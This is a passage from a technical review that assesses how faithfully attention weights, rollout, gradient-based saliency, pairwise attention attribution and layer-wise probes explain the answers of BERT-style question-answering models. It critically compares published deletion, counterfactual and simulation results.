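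The evidence for rollout is weakest on DistilBERT, the tested model most like BERT. On this smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned to classify film reviews, rollout and flow had only a slight advantage over raw attention. On 100 examples, the correlation with input gradients in the last layer was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. The same correlations were 0.46, 0.54 and 0.61 for the small model described earlier.

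### Scores that depend on the output

Rollout ignores the feed-forward layers and the lengths of the value vectors, and assumes that the residual connection always counts for exactly half. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) add in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* that it gives the same result whichever class we want to explain. In a SQuAD model, "within" and "cloud" have different rows in the rollout matrix, but rollout can't distinguish the start logit of "within" from its end logit, or a word that raises a logit from one that lowers it.

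One remedy is to multiply each attention weight by its gradient, the rate at which the chosen logit changes with that weight. A weight of 0.6 with a gradient of −2 gets a score of −1.2, while a weight of 0.1 with a gradient of 5 gets 0.5. The word with more attention therefore counts as evidence against the answer.

Chefer and colleagues use a relevance score in place of the attention weight. Relevance propagation starts with a relevance of 1 at the chosen output and passes it back through the network. Each layer divides the relevance it receives among its inputs according to their contributions, so the total stays the same. For each layer they compute

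$$\bar A = I + \mathrm{mean}_h\big[(\nabla A \odot R)^+\big]$$

where $\nabla A$ holds the gradients of one head's attention weights, $R$ holds their relevance scores, $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and $^+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. They average over the heads $h$, multiply the matrices of all layers as in rollout, and read off the [CLS] row.

Their best evidence is from a Transformer that classifies images. They hid pixels from most to least relevant and measured the area under the accuracy curve, which is lower when accuracy falls sooner. It was 17.0 for their method, 20.1 for rollout and 24.0 for raw attention. They also applied the method to BERT-base, but only on film reviews. They left question answering to future work because the inputs in their benchmark exceeded BERT's 512-token limit.

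### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

That benchmark was *ERASER* (2019), a collection of datasets in which people have marked the snippets of text that support the right output. It is also the source of two standard deletion tests, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, compute them as

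$$\text{Comp} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k}\big[p(x) - p(x \setminus x_{k})\big], \qquad \text{Suff} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k}\big[p(x) - p(x_{k})\big]$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability the model gives to its original prediction, $x_k$ is the top $k$ percent of tokens by importance score, and $k$ takes the values 5, 10, 20 and 50. Comprehensiveness is the average drop in this probability when the top tokens are removed, so a good explanation has a high value. Sufficiency is the average drop when only the top tokens remain, so a good explanation has a low value.

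Suppose a model gives its prediction a probability of 0.90. The probability falls to 0.30 when the highlighted words are deleted and to 0.85 when only those words are kept. Comprehensiveness is the first drop, 0.60, and sufficiency is the second, 0.05. Both scores are very good, since higher is better for comprehensiveness and lower is better for sufficiency. If the text states the same fact twice and the explanation highlights only one of the statements, sufficiency will still look good but comprehensiveness will look bad, because the model can use the other statement.

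### Deleting words around an answer span

Deletion tests suit classifiers because the set of possible labels doesn't depend on the input, whereas a SQuAD model takes its answer from the input. If we delete the answer "within a cloud", the model no longer produces a start logit for "within" and has to give a different answer. Any importance score that ranks the answer's own words highest would therefore pass the comprehensiveness test, even if it revealed little about why the model chose them.

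Some scores would almost automatically rank a word highest in its own row. In the method of Chefer and colleagues, every layer's matrix is the identity plus a matrix with no negative entries, so every diagonal entry of the product of these matrices is at least 1. In the row for "within", the score for "within" itself is therefore always at least 1 and will usually be the highest.

A more informative test would leave the answer and the special tokens in place and delete only other words. It should also measure the answer's margin over the best rival span, not just the answer's own score. In the invented example from the start, "within a cloud" scores 9.6 and "ice crystals" scores 8.0. Suppose deleting "form" lowers both scores by 2, so the margin remains 1.6 and the answer stays the same. Suppose deleting "Where" instead lowers "within a cloud" to 7.6 but "ice crystals" only to 7.9. The margin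 is then −0.3, and the model changes its answer. Both deletions lower the original answer's score by 2, but only "Where" helped the model choose between the candidates.

Sufficiency is harder to test. If we keep only the answer and 5% of the other words, a SQuAD 1.1 model still has to return some span, and with so few to choose from, it might well return the right answer whichever words we kept. So the test would have to keep the rival candidate answers too, or use a SQuAD 2.0 model, which can abstain.

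The control should also delete the same number of random words at similar distances from the answer. Guan and colleagues found that a SQuAD model's performance collapses without the heads that attend to nearby tokens, so deleting the words next to the answer may hurt performance a lot regardless of what they mean.

### Whether a score has the right sign

Liu and colleagues argue that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and similar tests miss an important error. An explanation may pick out a word that matters a great deal but pushes *against* the prediction. Their violation test takes the token $x^*$ with the largest score in absolute value, removes it, and computes the change in the model's confidence:

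$$\Delta C = p(x) - p(x \setminus x^*)$$

If the score is positive, confidence should fall after the deletion, so $\Delta C$ should also be positive. If the score and $\Delta C$ have opposite signs, the explanation violates the test. The violation rate is the share of examples where this happens.

| Score | Violation rate, Transformers | Comprehensiveness, Transformers | Violation rate, other attention models | Comprehensiveness, other attention models |
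|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.468 | 0.028 | 0.425 | 0.060 |
| Raw attention | 0.454 | 0.136 | 0.309 | 0.248 |
| Rollout | 0.434 | 0.073 | – | – |
| Attention × gradient | 0.287 | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.359 |
| Attention × gradient, all layers | 0.212 | 0.318 | – | – |
| Relevance × gradient, all layers | 0.265 | 0.194 | – | – |
| Input × gradient | 0.501 | 0.090 | 0.121 | 0.310 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.419 | 0.120 | 0.095 | 0.370 |

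In Transformers, raw attention did hardly better than random scores on the violation test. The Transformer columns average two models that answer questions about images, VisualBERT and LXMERT. Neither is a text-only BERT, and the datasets did not include SQuAD. The other columns cover recurrent and convolutional networks on sentiment, news topics, paraphrases, inference and the easiest bAbI task, plus two non-Transformer models that answer questions about images. The gap between 0.454 and 0.309 could therefore come from the architecture or from the switch to images. Violations became more common when Liu and colleagues added layers to their text classifiers, which is some evidence that the architecture matters.

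Attention does better on comprehensiveness. In Transformers, raw attention has almost five times the comprehensiveness of random scores, so it does tend to find parts of the input that matter. But because attention weights are never negative, they can't show whether those parts raise or lower the model's confidence. The violation test is also strict in that it counts a tiny rise in confidence the same as a large one, and many image regions may have almost no effect when removed alone.

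Liu and colleagues' breakdown suggests that the gradient's size matters just as much as its sign to the success of attention × gradient, although they credit mainly the sign. On news topics, raw attention had a violation rate of 0.28. Using only the sign of the gradient reduced it to 0.18, using only its size reduced it to 0.07, and using both reduced it to 0.03. The size can't correct a wrong sign, so it must have helped by moving a different token to the top.

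Rollout did worse than raw attention on comprehensiveness, which is hard to reconcile with its good results on the verb task. Tracing attention through all the layers seems to help much more when the method also uses gradients.

### The case for saliency methods

Bastings and Filippova think it's a mistake to keep repairing attention. They consider a developer who wants to know which input words mattered most to one prediction. Saliency methods, such as integrated gradients, relevance propagation and deleting words one at a time, aim to show this. They start from the prediction and usually cover the whole computation back to the input words, whereas attention weights do neither. For this developer's goal, Bastings and Filippova write, "it is impossible to make an argument in favor of using attention as explanation".

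They also respond to the practical argument that attention is easy to get. Computing a gradient takes one line of code, and many saliency methods need at most one extra backward pass through the network. They ask why researchers, who often judge attention by how well it agrees with gradients, don't just use the gradients.

They do not endorse any one saliency method, but they distinguish sensitivity from saliency. The gradient alone measures sensitivity, which is how much the output would change if a word's vector changed. Multiplying the gradient by the vector estimates saliency, which is how much the word actually contributed. A model may be sensitive at a position where the actual word contributed very little.

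This is a good argument about what each method is meant to measure, but it doesn't show that saliency methods measure it accurately. In Transformers, they often do no better than attention. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Enjoy the Salience*, fine-tuned BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and SciBERT, on five classification tasks. They then removed tokens in order of importance until the model's decision changed. The table gives the average share of tokens they had to remove, so lower is better.

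| Score | Film reviews | News topics | Medical evidence | MultiRC | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Raw attention | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Input × gradient | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

Raw attention from [CLS] in the last layer beat both pure gradient methods on four tasks. On film reviews and tweets, input × gradient did about as well as picking words at random. Liu and colleagues found the same ranking for comprehensiveness in Transformers, with raw attention at 0.136, integrated gradients at 0.120 and input × gradient at 0.090. So deletion tests, at least, don't support a general preference for saliency methods over attention in Transformers.

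The most relevant dataset tested for SQuAD is MultiRC, which also covers reading comprehension, and no method did much better than chance on it. Deletion guided by the best score required removing 38% of the tokens, compared with 44% for random deletion. MultiRC was still a classification task, where [CLS] is the natural attention row to read, and the row for a start token may not work as well.

Chrysostomou and Aletras also trained models with a penalty that pulls the attention of [CLS] towards keywords. When they removed tokens in order of raw attention, the share they had to remove to change the prediction on MultiRC fell from 0.40 to 0.19. They conclude that the penalty makes explanations more faithful. But integrated gradients also improved on all five tasks, and they report no random deletions for the new models. The new models' predictions may just change more easily when any tokens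 are removed.

Deletion itself is a problem for all of these comparisons. On film reviews, the decision flipped only after more than half the words were gone, by which time the model was processing fragments unlike anything in its training data. Liu and colleagues tried to limit this distortion by averaging over three kinds of removal: cutting tokens out, blocking attention to them, and replacing them with a mask token. That makes the result less dependent on one artificial input, but an average of three artificial inputs isn't a natural one. (Changing passages so that they still read normally is a better remedy.)

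The result of such a test may not even hold for all of a single model's inputs. Won (2026), in *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?*, blocked attention to one layer at a time in a detector of fake voices. The attention weights predicted which layers mattered for replayed recordings (correlation 0.62) but not for synthetic speech (−0.28).

### Finding the real facts among fake ones

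*Interpretable Question Answering on Knowledge Bases and Text* (Sydorova, Poerner and Roth, 2019) presents a way to compare explanations of question answering without deleting words from sentences. The model is a memory network rather than BERT. It fills in a blank in a sentence by attending three times to a list of facts, some from a database and some from ordinary text.

In this test, the model received a list that mixed the real facts for each question with fake ones. The fakes were facts for an unrelated question with names from the current one swapped in, such as "eBay is the largest marketplace in the Disney". A check confirmed that the model could not answer from the fakes alone. If it still answered correctly with the mixed list, a real fact must have been responsible, so a good explanation should give its highest score to a real fact. The test could be run on 2,661 questions.

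| Explanation | Share of questions where a real fact ranked highest |
|---|---|
| Removing one fact at a time | 0.97 |
| LIME | 0.85 |
| Attention, third step | 0.80 |
| Attention, average of three steps | 0.78 |
| Attention, first step | 0.69 |
| Random | 0.55 |

LIME removes many random sets of facts and fits a simple linear model to the results. Attention clearly beat chance here, but removing each fact and recording the drop in the answer's score did much better. Removal also distorts the input less in this setting, because a list with one fact missing is still a normal list. However, the test is fairly easy, since it checks only that the top fact is real, not that the model used it, and a random choice passes more than half the time.

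Sydorova and colleagues then showed 25 people, mostly from computer science, the top five facts for two versions of the model, one much more accurate than the other. Both versions had given the same answer, and the participants judged which list explained it better. On a scale where 1 means complete trust in the better model and 0.5 means no preference, attention scored 0.386, LIME 0.476 and removal 0.524. The attention-based lists led people to prefer the worse model. With removal, they answered "difficult to say" 73% of the time, so that method mostly just avoided misleading them.

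A similar test would work for BERT. One could add sentences from another article to a SQuAD passage, with the names swapped, and check whether the highest-scoring word outside the answer belongs to the original passage.

### Agreement with people

Other studies test whether attention-derived scores pick the same words as people do, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Chefer and colleagues ran such a test on BERT and found that their scores matched the phrases people had marked in film reviews better than rollout or raw attention did. They didn't delete any words to see whether BERT had relied on them.

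Attention can be trained to look more human. In *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025) rewarded recurrent classifiers for attending to words that people had marked. The attention maps became more plausible on all three datasets, and accuracy fell on only one. The researchers chose recurrent models because early trials with models like BERT gave "little hope" of finding a single layer or head with plausible attention.

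Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, leaves BERT-base unchanged and trains a second network, ExpNet, to turn its attention weights into importance scores. For each token, ExpNet takes the last-layer weights from [CLS] to the token and from the token to [CLS] in each of the 12 heads, 24 numbers in all. A hidden layer of 16 units combines them into a score between 0 and 1. The training target is whether the token belongs to a marked word. People marked the hate-speech data. For film reviews and grammar, a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced the training labels, but people marked the test sets.

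Mihaila trained ExpNet on two of these tasks at a time and tested it on the third. It had a higher F1 than all the established methods on all three tasks:

| Task | ExpNet | Best established method | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.398 | 0.350 | 0.258 |
| Hate speech | 0.473 | 0.396 | 0.293 |
| Grammar | 0.468 | 0.356 | 0.387 |

Mihaila reports a 31% improvement on grammar, but the method used for comparison did worse there than random marking, as did every other established method.

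A more serious problem is that half of ExpNet's inputs can't have affected the predictions it explains. In the last layer, only the [CLS] row of attention weights can affect BERT's classifier, and the weights from other tokens *to* [CLS] are in other rows. Yet on hate speech, a version of ExpNet that used only these weights to [CLS] reached an F1 of 0.503, better than the full version. The weights must be correlated with the words people mark, perhaps because earlier layers have distinguished those words from the rest.

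## Attributing the answer to pairs of words, tested on changed passages

Scores for single tokens can't show which word in the question made a word in the passage matter. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives the example of a fact-checking model that must match "Rodney" in a claim with "Rodney" in the evidence. Token scores can mark both names as important without showing that the model connected them. Attention weights belong to pairs of tokens, so one solution is to keep the pairs and replace each weight with an attribution.

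Researchers can test such scores by editing the passage so that it still makes sense, then checking whether the scores predict how the model responds to the edited version. This avoids the broken text that a deletion test produces.

### Scaling attention up from zero

Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, applied integrated gradients to attention weights instead of words. The input text stays the same throughout. The attention weights start at zero, where no token draws on any other, and rise in proportion to their actual values. The attribution matrix for head $h$ is

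$$\mathrm{Attr}_h(A) = A_h \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A_h}\, d\alpha$$

where $F$ is the chosen output, $A$ holds the attention weights, $\alpha$ is the scale and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. In practice, a program runs the model with 5% of the attention, then 10%, and so on in 20 steps. It averages the gradients and multiplies each average by the actual weight. A weight of 0.9 with an average gradient of 0.1 gets a score of 0.09, while a weight of 0.4 with an average gradient of 5 gets 2.

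Captum's baseline already contained [SEP], so its maps could miss weights on that token that stayed the same between the baseline and the input. Hao and colleagues' method avoids this problem by raising every weight from zero. In one head they plotted, for a pair of sentences that BERT classed as a contradiction, the weights on [SEP] were large but their attributions were small. The highest attributions were for links between "don't" in one sentence and "I know" in the other. This is only one example, but it is better evidence than Captum's maps that a model can give [SEP] a lot of attention without relying on it.

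However, the path from zero passes through attention weights that a softmax never produces. Halfway along it, each row sums to 0.5 instead of 1. As with zeroing whole heads, later layers may then receive hidden states unlike any that occurred in training.

Hao and colleagues tested the method on BERT-base models for four classification tasks, none of them question answering. Removing the two heads with the highest attribution in every layer drastically reduced accuracy, while removing heads chosen by average attention weight had a smaller effect. But if they averaged over the whole attention matrix, that average can't distinguish between heads, because every row sums to 1 and so every head has the same average, $1/n$ for $n$ tokens.

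They also attacked the models by taking the word pairs with the highest attribution from some examples and inserting them into others. In an inference task, adding "with" and "math" to the second sentence of a pair lowered accuracy from 82.87% to 0.8% on pairs where one sentence follows from the other. They didn't try random words or highly attended ones for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the drop is due to choosing words by attribution.

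### Changing one layer at a time

Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021), in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, identified a problem with scaling the attention in all layers at once. Attention in a later layer depends on hidden states that earlier attention has affected. Setting every weight to a chosen value removes this dependence, so the gradients for the earlier layers may be wrong.

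Suppose a first-layer weight $a = 0.5$ affects the answer only by changing where the second layer attends. The second-layer weight is $b = 0.2 + 1.2a = 0.8$, and the logit is $F = 10b = 8$. If we scale both weights together, we set $b$ ourselves, so $a$ has no effect and gets an attribution of zero. If we scale only $a$ from 0 to 0.5 and let the model compute $b$, then $b$ rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and the logit from 2 to 8, so $a$ gets an attribution of 6.

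Layer-wise attention attribution does this for each layer $i$ in turn:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(A_i) = A_i \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_{/i}(\alpha A_i)}{\partial A_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $F_{/i}$ is the model with only layer $i$'s attention scaled and all other attention computed as usual. The score for a pair of tokens is the sum of its attributions over all heads and layers.

The drawback is that the attributions no longer add up to the logit. In the example, scaling only $b$ gives it an attribution of 8, so the two weights' attributions add up to 14 when the logit is only 8. Within one layer, the attributions still add up to the effect of switching off that layer's attention, but the sum over layers counts some effects more than once. Each link in the sum is also identified by position, and in late layers the vectors at those positions contain information from many words.

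This may not differ from the original method. Hao and colleagues present their formula for one layer and describe the starting point as tokens not attending to each other "in a layer", which suggests that the original was already layer-wise. Ye and colleagues interpreted the method as scaling all layers together and tested that version. Below, "attention attribution" refers to the version they tested.

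### Two films that may not be documentaries

One HotpotQA question is about whether two films are both documentaries. The model correctly answered "yes". It was a version of RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but a different pre-training. (A yes/no answer isn't a span of the passage, so such questions are not strictly extractive.)

Two methods that score single tokens, integrated gradients and DiffMask, highlighted "documentary" in the descriptions of both films. DiffMask learns which tokens it can hide without changing the model's output. A reader would naturally conclude that the model had checked each film's genre and found that they matched. The layer-wise method gave most of its attribution to links with the question and little to links involving "documentary", so its explanation looks worse.

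Ye and colleagues then replaced "documentary" with "romance" for the first film, the second, and both. The right answer to all three versions is "no", but the model kept answering "yes". This shows that it hadn't relied on the two films being documentaries, so the explanation that seemed less plausible was more faithful to the model.

### How a score becomes a prediction

To repeat this on many questions, Ye and colleagues made a set of changed passages for each question, ran the model on them and recorded whether its answer ever changed. They then tried to predict this using only an explanation of the original example. They reduced each explanation to one number and predicted a change (or, for some questions, no change) if the number was above a threshold. The percentage of correct predictions is the simulation accuracy.

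Take five questions with invented scores for the words that the experimenter will change.

| Score | Did the answer change? | Prediction with a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Yes | Change |
| 0.7 | Yes | Change |
| 0.4 | No | No change |
| 0.3 | Yes | No change (wrong) |
| 0.1 | No | No change |

The simulation accuracy is 80%, and no other threshold does better. A second measure, AUC, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen question whose answer changed has a higher score than a randomly chosen question whose answer did not. Five of the six possible pairs here are in the right order, so the AUC is 83%. Random scores would give 50% on average.

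The experiment had three sets of questions. The first was 50 yes/no questions from HotpotQA, such as "Were Ulrich Walter and Léopold Eyharts both from Germany?" The passages call one man German and the other French. Ye and colleagues tried all four combinations of the two nationalities and calculated the score by adding up the attributions of the nationality words. For pairwise methods, they added up the attributions of every pair that included one of those words.

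The model's answer changed for 26 of the 50 questions. For the other 24, it gave the same answer to all four versions even though the right answer varied, so it must have been wrong on at least one version of each.

The second set was 50 bridge questions from HotpotQA, which have a main part and a part that identifies someone or something. One asks for the fight song of the university whose main campus is in Lawrence, Kansas. A model could look for any fight song and ignore the rest of the question. To test this, two of the researchers each wrote a sentence to add to the passage that answers only the main part, such as "Texas Fight is a fight song of the University of Texas at Austin." The added sentences changed the model's answer on 56% of the questions. The score was the main part's share of the attribution to the whole question, and a high share predicted that an added sentence would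 change the answer.

In another bridge question, the strongest link was between "what government position" in the question and "United States Ambassador" in the passage. After the researchers added a sentence about Hillary Clinton's time as secretary of state, the model answered "United States secretary". This confirms the suspicion raised by the Malfunkshun question that a model can reach the right answer without following both steps.

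The third set came from adversarial SQuAD, for which Jia and Liang added distracting sentences to passages in 2017. The RoBERTa model scored 92.2 F1 on ordinary SQuAD and 68.0 on this version. Ye and colleagues kept 276 questions with more than three valid distractors each. They scored each question by the attribution of its names and numbers, such as "Florida", "Super Bowl" and "50" in "What Florida stadium was considered for Super Bowl 50". A model that uses those words should be harder to distract. In one case the layer-wise method showed the model relying on "what typeface" and not on "ABC", the company in the question, and a distractor changed the answer.

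### The results, and how far to trust them

These are the simulation accuracies.

| Source of the score | Yes/no | Bridge | Adversarial SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the more common outcome | 52.0 | 56.0 | 52.1 |
| Model's confidence | 64.0 | 66.0 | 58.3 |
| LIME | 72.0 | 74.0 | 67.7 |
| SHAP | 72.0 | 76.0 | 65.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 72.0 | 72.0 | 61.6 |
| DiffMask | 66.0 | 68.0 | 57.6 |
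| Archipelago | 56.0 | 62.0 | 58.6 |
| Attention attribution | 66.0 | 72.0 | 69.4 |
| Layer-wise attention attribution | 84.0 | 78.0 | 70.0 |

(SHAP fits a linear model to altered inputs, as LIME does, but chooses the weights of those inputs by a rule from game theory. Archipelago is a pairwise method that masks all but a few tokens.)

The layer-wise method had the highest accuracy on all three sets, but its lead is only convincing on the yes/no questions. There it made 42 correct predictions (84%) against 36 (72%) for integrated gradients, a statistically significant difference, and its AUC was also higher, at 87.9 against 75.2. On the bridge questions, it beat SHAP by one question, and its advantage over SHAP, integrated gradients and attention attribution was not significant. On adversarial SQuAD, its accuracy was less than a percentage point above that of attention attribution, and its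 AUC was slightly lower, at 72.1 against 72.5.

All the accuracies are somewhat inflated because Ye and colleagues chose the best threshold for each method on the same questions they tested it on. For example, the model's confidence had an AUC of 49.8 on the yes/no questions, no better than chance, but the best threshold still gave it an accuracy of 64%. If we gave the 50 questions random scores, the best threshold would average about 58% accuracy and reach 72% in fewer than one in a hundred tries, so the better results are not just due to the choice of threshold. A fairer test would set the threshold on some questions and measure accuracy on others.

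Ye and colleagues conclude that pairwise attributions suit reading comprehension better than token attributions. The table doesn't really support such a general claim. Archipelago, a pairwise method, was among the weakest on every set, and attention attribution did worse than three token methods on the yes/no questions. The test also discards the pairs, so in the question about the two astronauts, the score would be the same whether the model had linked "French" with "German" or with a comma. The results therefore support one particular method, but don't show that the links it finds are right.

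Ye and colleagues left raw attention out of their comparison, citing its known problems. This is the biggest gap for this report's question, because their table can't show how much better attribution is than the attention weights it starts from. They also tested RoBERTa rather than BERT.

### The order of the paragraphs

Ye and colleagues also shuffled the paragraphs. This often changed the model's answer, but they could not predict when it would from any of the attributions. They suspect the model had learned something about position, for example that the answer is usually in the first paragraph. Shuffling keeps every word in place within its paragraph, and the scores they used give no separate credit to a word's position.

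*Revisiting LRP* (2025) has since addressed part of this problem by extending relevance propagation to assign relevance to positions too, and reports that this can greatly improve explanations. It would be worth testing whether that relevance predicts which answers change when the paragraphs move.

Newer models are sensitive to order too. *Masking in Multi-hop QA* (2025) shuffled the documents for each question 20 times and ran the language model Qwen2.5 7B on every order. Performance with the best order was almost double that with the worst. Models also put more attention on a single document when they answered correctly, usually the document needed for the last step. Attention may therefore help predict whether an answer is right, but this is different from explaining why the model chose it.

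### Later tests on BERT

Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, did include raw attention. They tested layer-wise attribution on BERT-base and BART-base, which has a decoder as well as an encoder. The tasks were inference between two sentences (SNLI) and checking a claim against evidence (FEVER). Both require comparing two texts, as question answering does.

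Layer-wise attribution did poorly on the deletion test. Masking the tokens in its highest-ranked pairs usually changed the prediction less often than masking random tokens did.

They also trained a second model to imitate the first, with the explanation either marked in the text by symbols or added at the end. The table shows how much each explanation improved the F1 of the model imitating BERT.

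| Task | Format | Layer-wise attribution, pairs | Raw attention, pairs | Integrated gradients, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Symbols | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| SNLI | Added text | 1.7 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| FEVER | Symbols | 4.3 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| FEVER | Added text | 4.2 | 5.5 | 1.9 |

Layer-wise attribution did better than raw attention in one format and worse in the other. With BART, raw attention did better in three of the four comparisons. The layer-wise pairs helped more than token-level integrated gradients on FEVER and less on SNLI, for both models and both formats. Pairs may therefore be more useful for some tasks than others, but these results give little reason to prefer layer-wise attribution to the raw weights. This test doesn't replicate the one by Ye and colleagues, because the second model predicted the output for the same input that had been explained to it, whereas Ye and colleagues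 predicted answers to changed passages.

Sun and colleagues got better results overall by grouping linked words into phrases. *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans* (2023) had argued for this grouping because links between phrases make more sense to readers than links between single tokens.

### Predicting what larger language models will do

Tests of this kind have continued with models that generate text. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) used other models to generate the changed inputs, which keeps them close to natural text without the need to write them by hand. Results about the attribution methods were consistent across generators, but not across other ways of replacing tokens. In *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for predicting a model's behaviour on new inputs, attention-based explanations did not improve predictions on average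 compared with having no explanation.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, also used SQuAD 2.0 but changed the question instead of the passage. They explained the answers of three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A judge, GPT-5-mini, then predicted each model's answer to a second question on the same passage, with and without the explanation. They tested 1,204 pairs of questions. The table shows the gain in exact match, in percentage points.

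| Explanation | Llama-3 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important token | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Most important sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Model's step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Naming a sentence helped a lot, but naming a single token barely helped. The judge still gained 18.2 points on average when it received Llama-3's reasoning and had to predict the *other* models' answers, so much of what helped was information about the passage rather than insight into the model. Hong and Roth left out attention-based methods, partly because generative models lack standard implementations of them and partly because researchers dispute whether attention explains anything.

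Raw attention has done better when researchers train a way of combining the heads. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) trains a weight for each head to predict the effect of removing part of a language model's source text. The method performed about as well as others that need far more computation. A weighted combination of heads might therefore have been a strong competitor in the RoBERTa experiment, which makes the lack of a comparison with raw attention there more regrettable.

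### Why not just run the model?

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives a theoretical reason not to expect too much from such predictions. It studies attribution methods that are complete, as integrated gradients and SHAP are, and that treat features separately when a model does. It proves that, for reasonably flexible models, no way of using these attributions to infer how the output responds to a changed feature is guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

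The earlier example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat helps to show why. With a baseline of 0, this function and $F(x) = x/2$ both have an integrated-gradients attribution of 1 at $x = 2$. If $x$ increases to 3, the first function stays at 1 and the second rises to 1.5. The attributions are identical because they describe the whole path from the baseline, while the question is about what happens near $x = 2$.

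The theorem concerns the worst case over many possible models, so it doesn't contradict an accuracy of 84% on one trained model. It also doesn't directly cover attributions to attention weights. But there is a strong case here for the alternative that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, running the model on changed inputs. Once someone has written the three changed versions of the documentary passage, three runs of the model show whether its answer changes. Layer-wise attribution with 20 steps per layer takes 240 runs, with gradients, in a 12-layer model, and gives only a guess about whether the answer will change.

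Attribution could still be useful for finding changes that nobody has thought of, like inserting "with" and "math". But Ye and colleagues didn't test that use, because they decided which words to change before they looked at the scores.

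## Probing the hidden states layer by layer

Attention weights and attributions describe links between tokens. In 2019, after Jain and Wallace had cast doubt on attention as an explanation, van Aken and colleagues examined the hidden states instead. They asked what information a question-answering model has about the question and the passage after each layer, and whether this information explains its answers.

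### How to build a probe

Suppose we want to know whether layer 7 of a SQuAD model distinguishes the sentence containing the answer from the rest of the passage. We freeze the model's parameters, run it on many questions and save the hidden states after layer 7. For each sentence, we pool the vectors of its tokens into one vector, for example by averaging them. We then train a probe, a small classifier, to predict from this vector whether the sentence contains the answer, and test it on new questions:

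$$z = \mathrm{pool}\{h_i^{(7)} : i \in \text{sentence}\}, \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2\, g(W_1 z)\big)$$

Here $h_i^{(7)}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer 7, $g$ is a simple nonlinear function, and $p$ holds the probabilities of the two labels. Training adjusts only the probe's matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$. Training a new probe for each layer gives 12 scores for BERT-base and 24 for BERT-large.

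Van Aken and colleagues built probes of this kind for BERT-base models fine-tuned on SQuAD and bAbI and a BERT-large model fine-tuned on HotpotQA. For comparison, they also probed both sizes of BERT before fine-tuning. There were five probing tasks:

- assign a named entity to one of 18 categories
- decide whether two mentions refer to the same entity (coreference)
- identify the relation between two entities
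- classify a question by the type of answer it needs
- decide whether a sentence is a supporting fact for a question

Only the last task used the question-answering datasets themselves. The others came from separate collections of labelled text.

Fine-tuning hardly changed the scores on the first three tasks, so BERT had learned most of what they require in pre-training. Scores peaked first for named entities, then in later layers for coreference and relations, and near the end for supporting facts. For question type, the training task made a difference. From layer 5 on, the SQuAD model did better than BERT without fine-tuning, while the bAbI model lost some information about question type. Van Aken and colleagues suggest that bAbI's stories are so formulaic that a model can recognise candidate answers without using the question type.

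### Four phases in answering one question

They also plotted the hidden states of individual examples, using principal component analysis (PCA) to keep only the two directions in which the vectors vary most. They report that BERT-base's vectors have 512 dimensions instead of 768, apparently confusing the vector size with the maximum input length.

Van Aken and colleagues describe four phases. Their main example is the question "What is a common punishment in the UK and Ireland?" The passage begins by listing detention among the most common school punishments in the United States, the UK, Ireland, Singapore and elsewhere. The model correctly answers "detention".

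| Phase | What the plot shows | Related probe results |
|---|---|---|
| Topical clusters | Words about school form one group and countries another | Low scores in early layers |
| Linked entities | "Detention", "schools" and the countries that use detention are in one cluster | Scores for entities, coreference and relations rise |
| Question matched with supporting fact | The question's words lie among those of the first sentence | Score for supporting facts rises |
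| Answer separated | "Detention" lies apart from the other tokens | Scores on the general language tasks fall |

The evidence for the first and last phases comes from the plots. No probe tested for topical clusters or for a separated answer, and the scores in those rows would fit many other descriptions. Probes give more support to the two middle phases. However, the scores for linked entities come from other texts and hardly depend on fine-tuning, so they can't show how the model connected "detention" with Ireland.

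The fourth phase is also close to inevitable when a model answers confidently. Suppose "detention" has a start probability of 0.9 in an input of 150 tokens. The other 149 tokens share the remaining 0.1, so the start logit of "detention" must exceed their average by at least 7.2. Since start logits are dot products with the start vector $S$, the final hidden state of "detention" must lie far from most of the others in the direction of $S$. The plot therefore shows that the model has picked its answer, which we already knew from the output.

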